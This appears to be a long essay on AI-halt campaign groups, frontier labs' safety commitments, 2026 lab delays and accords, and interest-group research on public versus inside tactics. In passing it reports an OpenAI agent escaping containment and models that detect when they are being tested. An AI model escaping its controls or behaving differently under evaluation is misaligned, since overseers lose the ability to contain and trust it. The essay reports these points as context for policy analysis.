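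OpenAI has since changed its position, saying in 2026 that it would argue for global standards on when AI development should slow or stop, alongside voluntary standards written by the labs. Some safety practices are also no longer purely voluntary. Laws like California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require labs to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a lab that doesn't could now be breaking the law. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how it meets California's act and the European Union's code of practice.

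### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. No accident had prompted the delay. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, particularly security against theft.

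In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

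The two assessments are compatible because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses by the delay, while the forecasters are estimating its effect on everyone else. When one lab delays a single training run, its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. A lab acting alone can therefore make a real sacrifice and barely delay dangerous AI, as the race argument implies.

The estimate comes from a model of a future nobody can observe. Lifland also has a reason to find small delays inadequate, because he wants AI research paused as soon as possible. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would be 10 to 15 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

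The delay also complicates the story of Anthropic's broken promise, because Anthropic held back even after it had stopped promising to pause. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. A lab's behaviour can therefore be better than its written commitments as well as worse. This is some reason to trust the people now in charge, but a government cannot rely on it, because the same people could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

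### What kind of distrust the record supports

The charge that lab leaders are dishonest has the least support. The nearest thing to deception in these cases is Google's incomplete answer about testing, which falls far short of a plan to mislead the public about catastrophe. Anthropic announced its own retreat and published a list of the changes, and OpenAI held back a model it wanted to sell. But the evidence can't rule out dishonesty. Successful deception leaves no public record, labs advertise their restraint, and campaigners look for broken promises, so nobody has a representative sample of how labs behave.

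The claim that promises give way under competition has better support, mainly because Anthropic itself said so. The 2026 pauses narrow the claim by showing that labs will accept delays of days or weeks, at least after a scare or when their leaders are worried. But no lab has stopped for long enough to fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic withdrew the one promise that might have required it to. We can't be sure what a lab would do until one faces that choice, but a government would take a large risk by assuming that the lab would stop.

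The cases most clearly support the complaint that the promises are too weak. Google could delay a safety report because the Seoul commitments set no deadline, and OpenAI can decide when it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. A more worrying case involved no loophole. OpenAI carried out a safety programme in August after a serious accident, and an agent still escaped about a month later.

In its September 2026 policy, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because it doesn't yet know how to make such arguments as rigorous for AI, a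 problem that even a perfectly honest lab would have.

The labs' record gives halt groups a stronger argument against relying on voluntary promises than against the character of the people who make them. It doesn't establish that only a halt would be safe. Someone who thinks alignment is solvable could respond to the same cases by asking for published reports, outside inspectors and fines. MIRI's case for a ban therefore also depends on its premise that alignment is far from solved.

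### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a new AI safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

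The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
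| Bring minimum standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are partly meant to stop accidents like OpenAI's. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

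These promises are easier to check than the Seoul commitments, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or doesn't. If a lab misses the deadline, competition will be a poor excuse, since hiring an auditor needn't slow its research. For the same reason, even if all six companies meet every deadline, that will show little about whether they would keep a promise that harmed their business. That will become clear only if an auditor finds a problem serious enough to delay a valuable model. The companies haven't agreed when the auditors must finish their work.

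## Comparing critics with and without access to the labs

If the groups campaign because nobody at the labs will listen to them, people who work at the labs should seldom want a halt. Comparing critics inside and outside the labs is one way to test this. The closest comparison is from September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers who agreed about the danger made opposite choices.

### Two researchers with the same fear

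Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he announced on 8 September that he was resigning and leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone to build systems this dangerous. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

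The one who left and the one who stayed seem to have disagreed about whether a worried person should keep working at a lab during a race. Neither access nor fear explains their different choices. Coxon knew the case for staying. Calcalist quotes him as writing that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly", while many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake. If he is right, OpenAI's staff would need convincing of the danger before they wanted to stop, and Anthropic's would need proof that their rivals had stopped too.

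Coxon complained mostly about the race between AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had little time to see this happen. He also didn't clearly ask for a halt, and Forlini (2026) criticised him for not explaining what anyone should do about the danger.

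Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) shortly after he left. He asks for more disclosure, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies meet minimum safety standards. He thinks that just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. But he doubts that politicians will restrain the labs while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing, so he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Benton shares the halt groups' fear and their belief that competition makes every lab neglect safety, but he asks for much less than they do.

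### Sorting the critics

Other lab employees gave their views in 2025, in an online debate about whether safety researchers should publicly support a ban. One person who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. This employee was about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the current course, but thought their job probably did good overall because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence. The employee would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way.

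A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed about the ban. The researcher thought that it had no realistic political prospects, that governments would implement it badly, and that some plans based on current methods might solve alignment.

The table below counts people as having access if they have worked at a lab or dealt directly with its leaders.

| | Want a binding halt | Oppose one, or ask for something less |
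|---|---|---|
| Access, now or in the past | **Geoffrey Hinton**, formerly of Google, signed FLI's call for a prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public wants it. **MIRI** thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. **The Anthropic employee** thinks the present course is reckless. | **Hubinger** thinks Anthropic is trying its best, and asked for no halt in his reply to Coxon. **Benton** wants outside checks first. **The DeepMind researcher** thinks a ban is unrealistic. |
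| No access | **PauseAI** thinks competition would defeat a lab that stopped alone. | **The American Enterprise Institute** thinks China wouldn't join. |

Coxon fits neither column because he condemned the race without proposing a ban. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, but he trained some of the labs' researchers and briefed the UN Security Council in the same session as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, so he doesn't fit either row.

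The top left cell contains several clear counterexamples to the strongest version of the position explanation, on which only people the labs ignore want a halt. One would be enough to refute it. But the number of names in each cell doesn't show how common each view is, because the table includes only people who said something in public, and a researcher who believes a lab is doing fine has little reason to announce it. The more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter are a much larger sample, but they asked for help with pacing AI development, not for a halt.

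The columns also depend on the wording of the question. An OpenAI employee in the 2025 debate opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate, allowing a sudden burst of progress afterwards. But the same employee would happily have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence, agreed in advance. PauseAI would count this employee as an opponent, while ControlAI might see a potential ally.

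### Tegmark's two camps

After FLI released its 2025 statement, Max Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. People in Camp A want to race to superintelligence safely. They think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their company or country should build it first. People in Camp B think nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, end human power or cause extinction. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to support self-regulation, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts approve them.

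Tegmark thought it too simple to say that funding from the labs predicts which camp someone belongs to. He mentioned the lab employee who would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. If that employee described his situation accurately, a job at a lab can keep people from saying what they think.

One critic replied that Tegmark had misunderstood a position that many people hold. The critic wanted strong global coordination but also preparation for a world without it, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. The Anthropic employee held much the same view. This position combines Camp B's goal with Camp A's conduct, and it makes sense in the trust dilemma, where a lab should stop if it expects its rivals to stop and otherwise carry on. Tegmark's scheme leaves out people who hold it, though they may be some of the halt groups' most useful allies inside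 the labs.

Another reply suggested sorting plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can support both. The person who suggested this was pessimistic about alignment, and thought Plan 2 got so much more funding that even people who considered Plan 1 a long shot should expect extra money to do more good there. A commenter objected that the plans can still interfere with each other, because if respected researchers work only on Plan 2, the public may infer that they consider the danger manageable.

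People also refused to sign for reasons unrelated to racing. The OpenAI employee who feared that a prohibition would push development into secrecy supported thoughtful regulation and considered transparency essential, but also thought that laws based on such a vague statement would turn out badly. Another critic, who had signed the 2023 statement about extinction, would happily have supported waiting until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but objected to requiring public support because the public has often opposed things that turned out well. FLI included that condition partly because it thinks the public has a right to decide, so this critic disagreed with FLI more about democracy than about AI.

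A small poll of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, also suggests that views divide into more than two camps. Of 39 people, 13% never wanted anyone to build human-level general AI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, 21% wanted one after a particular event or threshold, and 31% preferred other regulation. Such a small, self-selected group can't represent the movement, and one commenter pointed out that none of its large donors had voted.

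### How access could change what someone believes

Salary and equity give lab employees a reason to believe their work is justified. Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, although Axios reports that he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Money can't explain why Hubinger fears AI, since Benton, whom he used to manage, says Hubinger was working on these problems long before anyone made money from language models. But it could still influence his judgement that Anthropic is a good place to work on them.

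People can also deceive themselves without being paid by a lab. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) describes how he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Once ChatGPT appeared, he couldn't keep doing this, and in March 2023 he signed FLI's pause letter (Fortune, 2023). Friendship and status may have a similar effect. One writer who is worried about AI guessed that the wish to feel important or in control biases people at the labs more than the desire for wealth does. Campaigners face the same temptation, because leading a movement to save the world also makes a person feel important.

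Lab employees have better information than outsiders about what their systems can do. Coxon told Axios that people at the labs now deal every day with models that detect when they are being tested. If this inside information were reassuring, we would expect lab employees to be calm, but Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified. The information is less useful for judging a ban, which depends on whether governments can agree to one and enforce it. The DeepMind researcher's main objection was political, and working in AI research gives no special knowledge of diplomacy.

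Self-selection could make access to the labs look influential even if it never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI researchers want a halt, and that no one changes their opinion after being hired. If 10% of those who want a halt take a job at a lab, compared with 40% of those who don't, the labs employ 50 supporters of a halt and 200 other people. A survey would then find that 20% of researchers inside the labs support a halt, compared with 60% outside.

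Following the same person before and after a job would be more informative. Joe Carlsmith spent years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, studying how AI might seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. His fear of AI therefore came before the job and didn't keep him from taking it. His announcement also illustrates a problem with this kind of evidence, because he showed it to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself, but readers can't tell how much other lab employees leave out.

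Even following one person over time may not show whether leaving a lab changed their mind or let them speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI, but Bengio changed his mind at about the same time without leaving a lab. New models probably influenced both of them, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and worked at Meta at the time, saw the same models and opposed the 2023 letter. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asks how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so strongly, and looks for part of the answer in psychology. He may be right, but any opinion can be explained psychologically, including his own.

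### The dispute over the "inside game"

If some people at the labs secretly support a halt, the table puts them in the wrong column. Soon after the labs began adopting scaling policies in 2023, Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, and his co-author Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of secretly supporting a halt.

Leahy and Gabe heard many people say that stopping AI would be best but was impossible. These people expected to lose influence if they asked for something that sounded extreme, so they publicly backed milder measures and kept quiet about what they really wanted. They called this playing an inside game, but Leahy and Gabe call it lying for personal gain because it predictably gives others a false impression and gains the speaker influence.

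Leahy and Gabe's practical complaint is more persuasive than the accusation of lying. When they asked politicians and others to support a halt, they often heard that most safety experts disagreed with them. Experts who privately wanted a halt but publicly praised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had helped create that impression. Leahy and Gabe argue that such people help set the limits of acceptable opinion that they complain about.

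One respondent compared the inside game to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 while preferring $20. Such a campaigner is compromising, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting more. A second respondent, an animal advocate, argued that social movements rarely make progress if they refuse to compromise. A third asked whether most people at the labs believed in a halt, and worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

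The third objection is the most serious, because an accusation of hidden belief is hard to disprove. The 2025 debate provides a little evidence on both sides. One participant supported a global ban or pause and admitted to having often said so in conversation but never explicitly in public, which is what Leahy and Gabe would predict. But the DeepMind researcher and two OpenAI employees gave detailed reasons for opposing a ban.

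The DeepMind researcher also explained how a large company can discourage frankness without punishing anyone's beliefs. Employees need permission to speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and the communications department often insists on the right to edit the episode. Someone who causes an embarrassing headline will probably stop getting permission. The researcher considered this normal for a big company and thought listeners should assume an employee isn't fully speaking their mind. If so, politicians learn little from how few employees publicly call for a halt.

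Nate Soares of MIRI replied that this silence does harm, because elected officials notice that the labs talk about risk but never ask governments to shut everyone down, and they doubt that the labs mean it. He suggested that researchers who think a stop would be better should mention it briefly whenever they speak in public. He thought even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a handful would matter when Hinton had already spoken out, and feared that executives would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers. The researchers would then lose their influence over technical choices and over the few people who make the big decisions.

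The DeepMind researcher favoured arguing the case loudly on internal channels, and Soares accepted that for a researcher with no public profile this was probably even better than speaking out. They still disagreed about people with an audience. Soares thought that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because they had casually said the race was crazy, the researcher could probably do more good elsewhere.

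Employees may also fear worse penalties than they would actually face. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to fear. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium regularly said so at work, with few social consequences. Hubinger has since said publicly that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, and he still leads a team there. So Anthropic, at least, lets employees speak quite openly about danger, though saying that a company lacks a plan challenges it less than asking governments to close it.

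### Whether worried staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, Bengio publicly urged researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. He acknowledges that they have good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that an American company must build advanced AI before China or a less moral American rival does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

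Bengio's appeal is partly an effort to recruit, and he would benefit if people followed his advice. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he invites the researchers to join this kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he could hardly ask people to give up their careers without suggesting an alternative.

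He also differs from the halt groups in having little faith that governments will regulate in time. He hasn't given up on them. Five days later, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he had signed a new appeal to governments. But resignations give him a way to put pressure on the labs without waiting for a law, because a lab would have to slow down if enough indispensable people left.

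It is doubtful that labs need their safety researchers. The DeepMind researcher argued in 2025 that a lab could survive losing all of them, because many other employees train models to do what users want, and politicians would accept that as alignment work. Soares thought a mass resignation would alarm politicians because the labs use alignment research to justify what they do. A lab might therefore be able to continue its technical work without safety staff but lose political support.

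Coxon's case gives Soares some support. Forlini reports that his post had more than 150 million views within two days, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when lab chief executives called for a slowdown. A tenth resignation would probably attract less notice than his did. A resignation can also leave the public unsure why the person left. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards work, quit in February 2026, NE Herald's *'World in peril’* (2026) reported that many observers suspected compromises on safety, but his letter described several interconnected crises in the world, not only AI.

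Individual researchers face a smaller version of the labs' own problem. Benton reports that many of them fear that if they quit, less conscientious people will replace them. A researcher who leaves alone may give up influence without slowing anything down, but might gladly leave as part of a large group. Tegmark had tried to solve this problem for signatures by letting lab employees promise to sign if enough of their colleagues did. Bengio's letter asks each reader to decide alone, so it doesn't help the Anthropic employee who would quit only if enough people at other labs agreed.

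## What studies of interest groups say about access and public campaigning

Four organisations are too few to show whether a lack of access usually drives a group to campaign in public. Political scientists have surveyed many hundreds of unions, business associations and campaign groups on this question. According to an older theory, groups go public because they are losing in private or because officials won't see them. The surveys mostly contradict this theory, but they measure access to governments, whereas the halt groups lack access to companies.

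### Three theories of why groups go public

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, thought that the outcome of a conflict depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever Harry does. The side that expects to win therefore tries to keep the quarrel private, while the losing side tries to bring other people in. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he wrote that pressure tactics begin when "the losers in a private conflict find themselves in an intolerable situation" and appeal to public authority.

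FLI fits this theory fairly well, since it spent years getting lab leaders to agree with it before it asked governments for a prohibition. ControlAI and PauseAI fit less well because they had no private dispute to lose. The theory also assumes that the stronger side wants to keep the government out. That may not be true in a race, because labs in a prisoner's dilemma would all gain from a rule that bound them all.

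Schattschneider warned that opponents are less dangerous to a cause than a bigger, unrelated conflict that takes over the public's attention and loyalty. He thought nationalism was the most powerful such conflict. He offered this as a way of looking at politics, and said such a view can't be proved. For groups that want AI development halted, the obvious danger of this kind is the rivalry between the United States and China, since a voter who distrusts AI companies may still want American ones to beat Chinese ones.

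Michael Lipsky, who wrote about civil rights and anti-poverty protests in the United States, asked in *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968) how people with little power can influence anyone. In his account, they can't bargain with their target because they have nothing it wants. They protest instead, and media coverage reaches people whose opinion matters to the target, whom he calls its reference publics. The target then responds to those people. Fifteen people sitting in a mayor's office, for example, may be able to reach a wider public that can force the mayor to act, even though they can't do so themselves.

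PauseAI's 2025 dispute with Google followed these steps: a protest, a letter signed by parliamentarians, and then a public reply from Google. Lipsky also distinguishes symbolic rewards, such as reassuring statements aimed mainly at the reference publics, from material ones. Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments was symbolic. Google also gave the British government's testers Gemini 3 Pro before release, which was a material reward, although it may have had other reasons for doing so.

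According to Lipsky, protest leaders have to satisfy four audiences at once: their own members, the media, third parties, and whoever can grant the demand. Angry language can hold a group together when its members have little hope of a quick result, but it may put off the people the group needs to persuade. PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out partly over this problem.

Lipsky's theory fits PauseAI better than the other groups. FLI has money and famous supporters, so it isn't powerless in his sense. He would also describe its work with people who already oppose superintelligence as forming an alliance, which he treats as a different strategy from protest.

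Wyn Grant, a British political scientist, divided groups into insiders, whom the government regularly consults, and outsiders. Marsh, Toke and colleagues credit him with developing the distinction, which became influential in Britain, in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*. On this view, outsider tactics are mainly for groups that are unwilling or unable to become insiders, so a group that uses them may have turned down insider status rather than been excluded.

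*Interest Groups and Public Policy* points out that people use Grant's labels for both a group's status and its strategy. This makes it easy to assume that status determines strategy. MIRI is a counterexample, because in early 2023 it was taking its case to the public while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still asking for its comments. The same article distinguishes consultation from bargaining, which is similar to our distinction between access and leverage. Altman consulted MIRI's Soares about his own essay, but didn't bargain with him over what OpenAI would do.

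In *Pressure Politics* (2004), Grant acknowledged new criticisms of his distinction between insider and outsider groups but still found it somewhat useful. Traditional insiders in Britain were changing their strategies, and protests against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals, had widened the range of direct action. Big business still had influence through the old private channels.

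### Whether groups with access campaign less

If groups turn to the public because they lack access to decision-makers, those with good access should use public tactics less. Binderkrantz (2005) tested this in *Interest Group Strategies* with a survey of all national interest groups in Denmark. Most groups contacted officials and members of parliament and also used public tactics, such as working through the media or mobilising their members. Groups that contacted decision-makers more also tended to use public tactics more. Groups with a privileged position contacted decision-makers more, but lacking one did not lead groups to use public tactics. Cause groups and groups that had to compete for members used public tactics most.

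*Customizing strategy* (Binderkrantz and Krøyer, 2012) reports a later, more detailed Danish survey. Binderkrantz and Krøyer wrote to 1,774 groups in 2008, and 44.9% replied. They analysed 577 after removing those that weren't active in politics or didn't describe an issue. Each group chose one issue it had recently worked on and reported how often it had used various tactics and how important they were. Binderkrantz and Krøyer used the answers to calculate scores for four strategies: lobbying officials, lobbying parliament, using the media, and protest, which covered strikes, direct action, demonstrations and petitions.

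They measured privileged access by asking whether officials sent the group draft bills for comment, gave it seats on public committees, asked it about those committees' statutes and composition, and initiated contact with it. The table shows how each characteristic relates to each strategy, holding the other characteristics constant.

| | Lobbying officials | Lobbying parliament | Media | Protest |
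|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 0.52 | 0.16 | *0.04* | *−0.07* |
| More staff working on politics | *0.06* | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Being a public interest group | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Goal benefits society broadly | *−0.02* | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Goal allows compromise | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Goal is technically complicated | 0.11 | *−0.02* | *−0.06* | −0.09 |
| Goal would bring major change | *0.02* | *0.05* | *0.03* | *0.00* |

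The 0.52 means that a group whose access is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher than another's tends to score about half a standard deviation higher on lobbying officials. Italics mark figures that chance could easily explain. The row for public interest groups compares them with a mixed category that includes hobby, occupational and religious associations.

Access is strongly related to lobbying officials, but the two measures overlap, because a group can respond to a request for comments only if it receives one. Access makes almost no difference to how much a group uses the media. Groups with access may protest slightly less, but the sample is too small to be sure. These results are consistent with lack of access having a weak effect on protest, but not with it being the main reason that groups in general go public.

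Each survey was taken at a single point in time, so the data don't show whether a group has always marched or began last year because a ministry stopped consulting it. The characteristics in the table also account for only about 15% of the variation in protest and 17% in use of the media. Most of the difference in how much groups protest therefore comes from factors that Binderkrantz and Krøyer did not measure.

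The 2005 survey also found an exception. The minority of groups that used civil disobedience and direct action had less contact with public servants than other groups did. Their tactics could have caused the lower level of contact or resulted from it. PauseAI's marches are milder than civil disobedience, so it's unclear whether the exception applies to PauseAI.

### How much the demand matters

The scale of the change that halt groups want may not explain why they campaign publicly. Binderkrantz and Krøyer found that groups seeking major change did not rely more on media and protest after accounting for the type of group, although they had expected such an effect. Public interest groups both want more change than most other groups and campaign more publicly, which makes the two appear connected. The goals in the survey ranged from keeping a ferry service to abolishing the Danish military.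 Even abolishing the military would have been a change within one small country, so the finding may not extend to a worldwide halt.

In Denmark, groups whose goals allowed compromise were more active in every way, including in the media, than groups with all-or-nothing demands. This is also surprising, because in theory groups with nothing to negotiate over should go public. MIRI's fear that bargaining would weaken a bill until it was useless is a reason to avoid some private deals, but such fears don't seem to lead groups in general to campaign publicly.

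Groups with technical goals lobby officials more, while groups with simple goals protest more. One of the survey's tests of a simple goal was whether the group could easily state it in a sentence, and FLI's call for a prohibition is one sentence long. MIRI's draft treaty has fifteen articles, and MIRI's governance team takes it to officials. But groups partly choose how simple their demands are. PauseAI's leaders chose theirs partly to suit a mass movement, so in their case the tactic influenced the demand.

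### The kind of group, its money and the openness of the system

Denmark is a small country with a long tradition of consulting organised interests, so results from there might not apply elsewhere. In *Gaining access or going public?*, Dür and Mateo (2013) surveyed national associations in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain. They compared business associations, professional associations and citizen groups, and found that the type of group strongly influenced whether it sought direct contact or launched public campaigns. The differences were largest among well-funded associations and among those working on distributive policy, which decides who receives public money and other benefits.

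Dür and Mateo found that money widened the differences between how citizen groups and business associations behave, which suggests that citizen groups don't campaign in public only because they can't afford lobbyists. In the Danish survey too, groups with more staff made more use of the media and protest. FLI kept campaigning publicly after it received a fortune in cryptocurrency, and MIRI did so after its reserves roughly tripled, so their behaviour is fairly typical of well-funded citizen groups. However, the type of group probably matters somewhat less here than in a dispute over subsidies, because a halt isn't a distributive policy.

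Beyers (2004) found that political institutions also significantly affected whether and how European associations combined public and inside strategies. According to Binderkrantz and Krøyer's summary, Hanspeter Kriesi and colleagues (2007) found that groups in the relatively closed political systems of France, Italy and Spain valued public activities more than groups in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland did.

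This is the best evidence in these studies for the position explanation. Within Denmark, groups with worse access don't campaign more, but groups do seem to campaign more publicly where the whole political system is hard to access. A frontier lab is harder to access than any of these governments, since it holds no public hearings and doesn't have to consult campaigners about its next model. ControlAI's work in Britain fits the same pattern, because parliament was open to the group and it took its case there.

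Groups may also have their own reasons to stay away from their opponents. Using a survey of about 2,000 groups in seven European countries, *The Logic of Brokerage* finds support for the idea that groups linking opposing sides can gain lasting advantages as insiders but risk their reputation and their members' support. A halt group that worked closely with a lab could face the same risk, especially after Leahy and Gabe alleged that people who played an inside game had lied. It might therefore keep its distance even from a lab that was willing to talk.

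### How activists choose tactics against companies

Research on activists and companies is closer to the halt groups' situation. Scholars use the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's behaviour without going through the state or the law. De Bakker and de Hond (2007), in *Activist Group Tactics to Influence Companies*, note that successful attempts are hard to explain, because companies see activists as having little to bargain with. This is the same lack of leverage as in Lipsky's problem of A and B, and a meeting with the company's chief executive wouldn't solve it.

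In *Ideologically motivated activism* (2007), Den Hond and De Bakker argue that activist groups choose different tactics because their ideologies differ. This is a theory rather than a survey finding, but it is plausible. Activists who think nobody should make a product can only ask a company to stop, so they have less to negotiate about than activists who think the company could make the product acceptable.

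On this theory, the halt groups may keep their distance from the labs because of their beliefs about superintelligence, even if they haven't lost any access. Better safety procedures at one lab wouldn't satisfy MIRI. Benton, however, thinks independent checks would help, and left Anthropic to join an organisation that assesses AI systems. But beliefs don't fully determine tactics. PauseAI wants to stop frontier development, yet it also pressed Google for a fuller safety report, and FLI grades labs on practices it evidently thinks they can improve.

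Tactics in actual campaigns also vary with the kind of activist. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox (2016), in *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, examined a large database of activists' actions against companies in many industries. Social movement organisations relied on boycotts and protests. Religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and proxy votes, in which shareholders vote on proposals at a company's annual meeting.

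Protests and boycotts received more media attention. Lawsuits and proxy votes received little, but they may have made investors see the company as riskier. The halt groups' plans depend mostly on publicity and legislation, as this research would predict for organisations of their type. The research also suggests that they have neglected a possible source of leverage, since a lab that needs billions from investors might care a great deal about how risky it looks.

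Protest can also create access. Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change* describes how protests at American universities in the late 1990s pushed Nike to change its position on conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike adopted a code of conduct and began auditing the factories in 1999, and it set up a corporate responsibility committee in 2001. It later became one of the retail companies most receptive to activists. A survey taken then would have found activists who had protested and who also had good access, though the protest came first.

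The Nike campaign is an encouraging example, but it was chosen because it worked. Nike could also meet the protesters' demands and keep selling shoes, whereas a lab that agreed to a halt would have to give up its main project. The closest parallel is a smaller demand, like the one PauseAI made of Google. If labs responded to enough such demands, they might become more open to the halt groups without coming closer to stopping AI development.

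Campaigners who use different tactics may achieve more together than any of them could alone. In *The sequential patterning of tactics*, Den Hond, de Bakker and de Haan describe how different tactics added to the pressure on companies in campaigns over working conditions in the sports clothing industry from 1988 to 2002. NEOMA, a French business school, reports on research into how activists who negotiated with organisations and others who pressured them from outside together advanced LGBT rights at work in France. PauseAI similarly argues for dividing the work among reformers and organisers. But the clothing and LGBT campaigns included people who negotiated with the organisations they wanted to change, and the groups that want AI development halted do little negotiating with the labs.

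### What carries over to the halt groups

The four groups would count as public interest groups in the Danish survey, because their members would gain nothing from a halt that other people wouldn't. Such groups lobby officials less than the comparison category does, and lobby parliament, use the media and protest more. The four groups do much the same. ControlAI briefs legislators, MIRI's staff appear on television and PauseAI marches. FLI's list of signatures would count as protest, because the survey put petitions in that category.

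Groups that want AI development halted campaign much as similar groups do on issues that involve no technological race or distrust of labs. Their choice of public tactics over quiet work with officials therefore needs little special explanation. Why they target governments rather than companies still needs explaining, and these surveys can't explain it because they included no questions about companies.

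The surveys could easily mislead readers about groups like ControlAI. ControlAI would count as a heavy user of inside tactics because it briefs lawmakers, though those briefings give it no access to an AI lab.

The survey's questions can be adapted to give a rough idea of a group's access to AI labs: whether it receives drafts of a lab's policies, sits on the lab's advisory bodies and gets calls from its staff. MIRI had the first kind of access at least once, when Altman sent Soares his essay. But a democratic government consults groups partly because they represent people who vote or have to obey its laws. A company has no such reason to listen to a group whose members are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A company may therefore find it easier to withdraw access, and lacking access might affect a group's tactics more than it does in Denmark.

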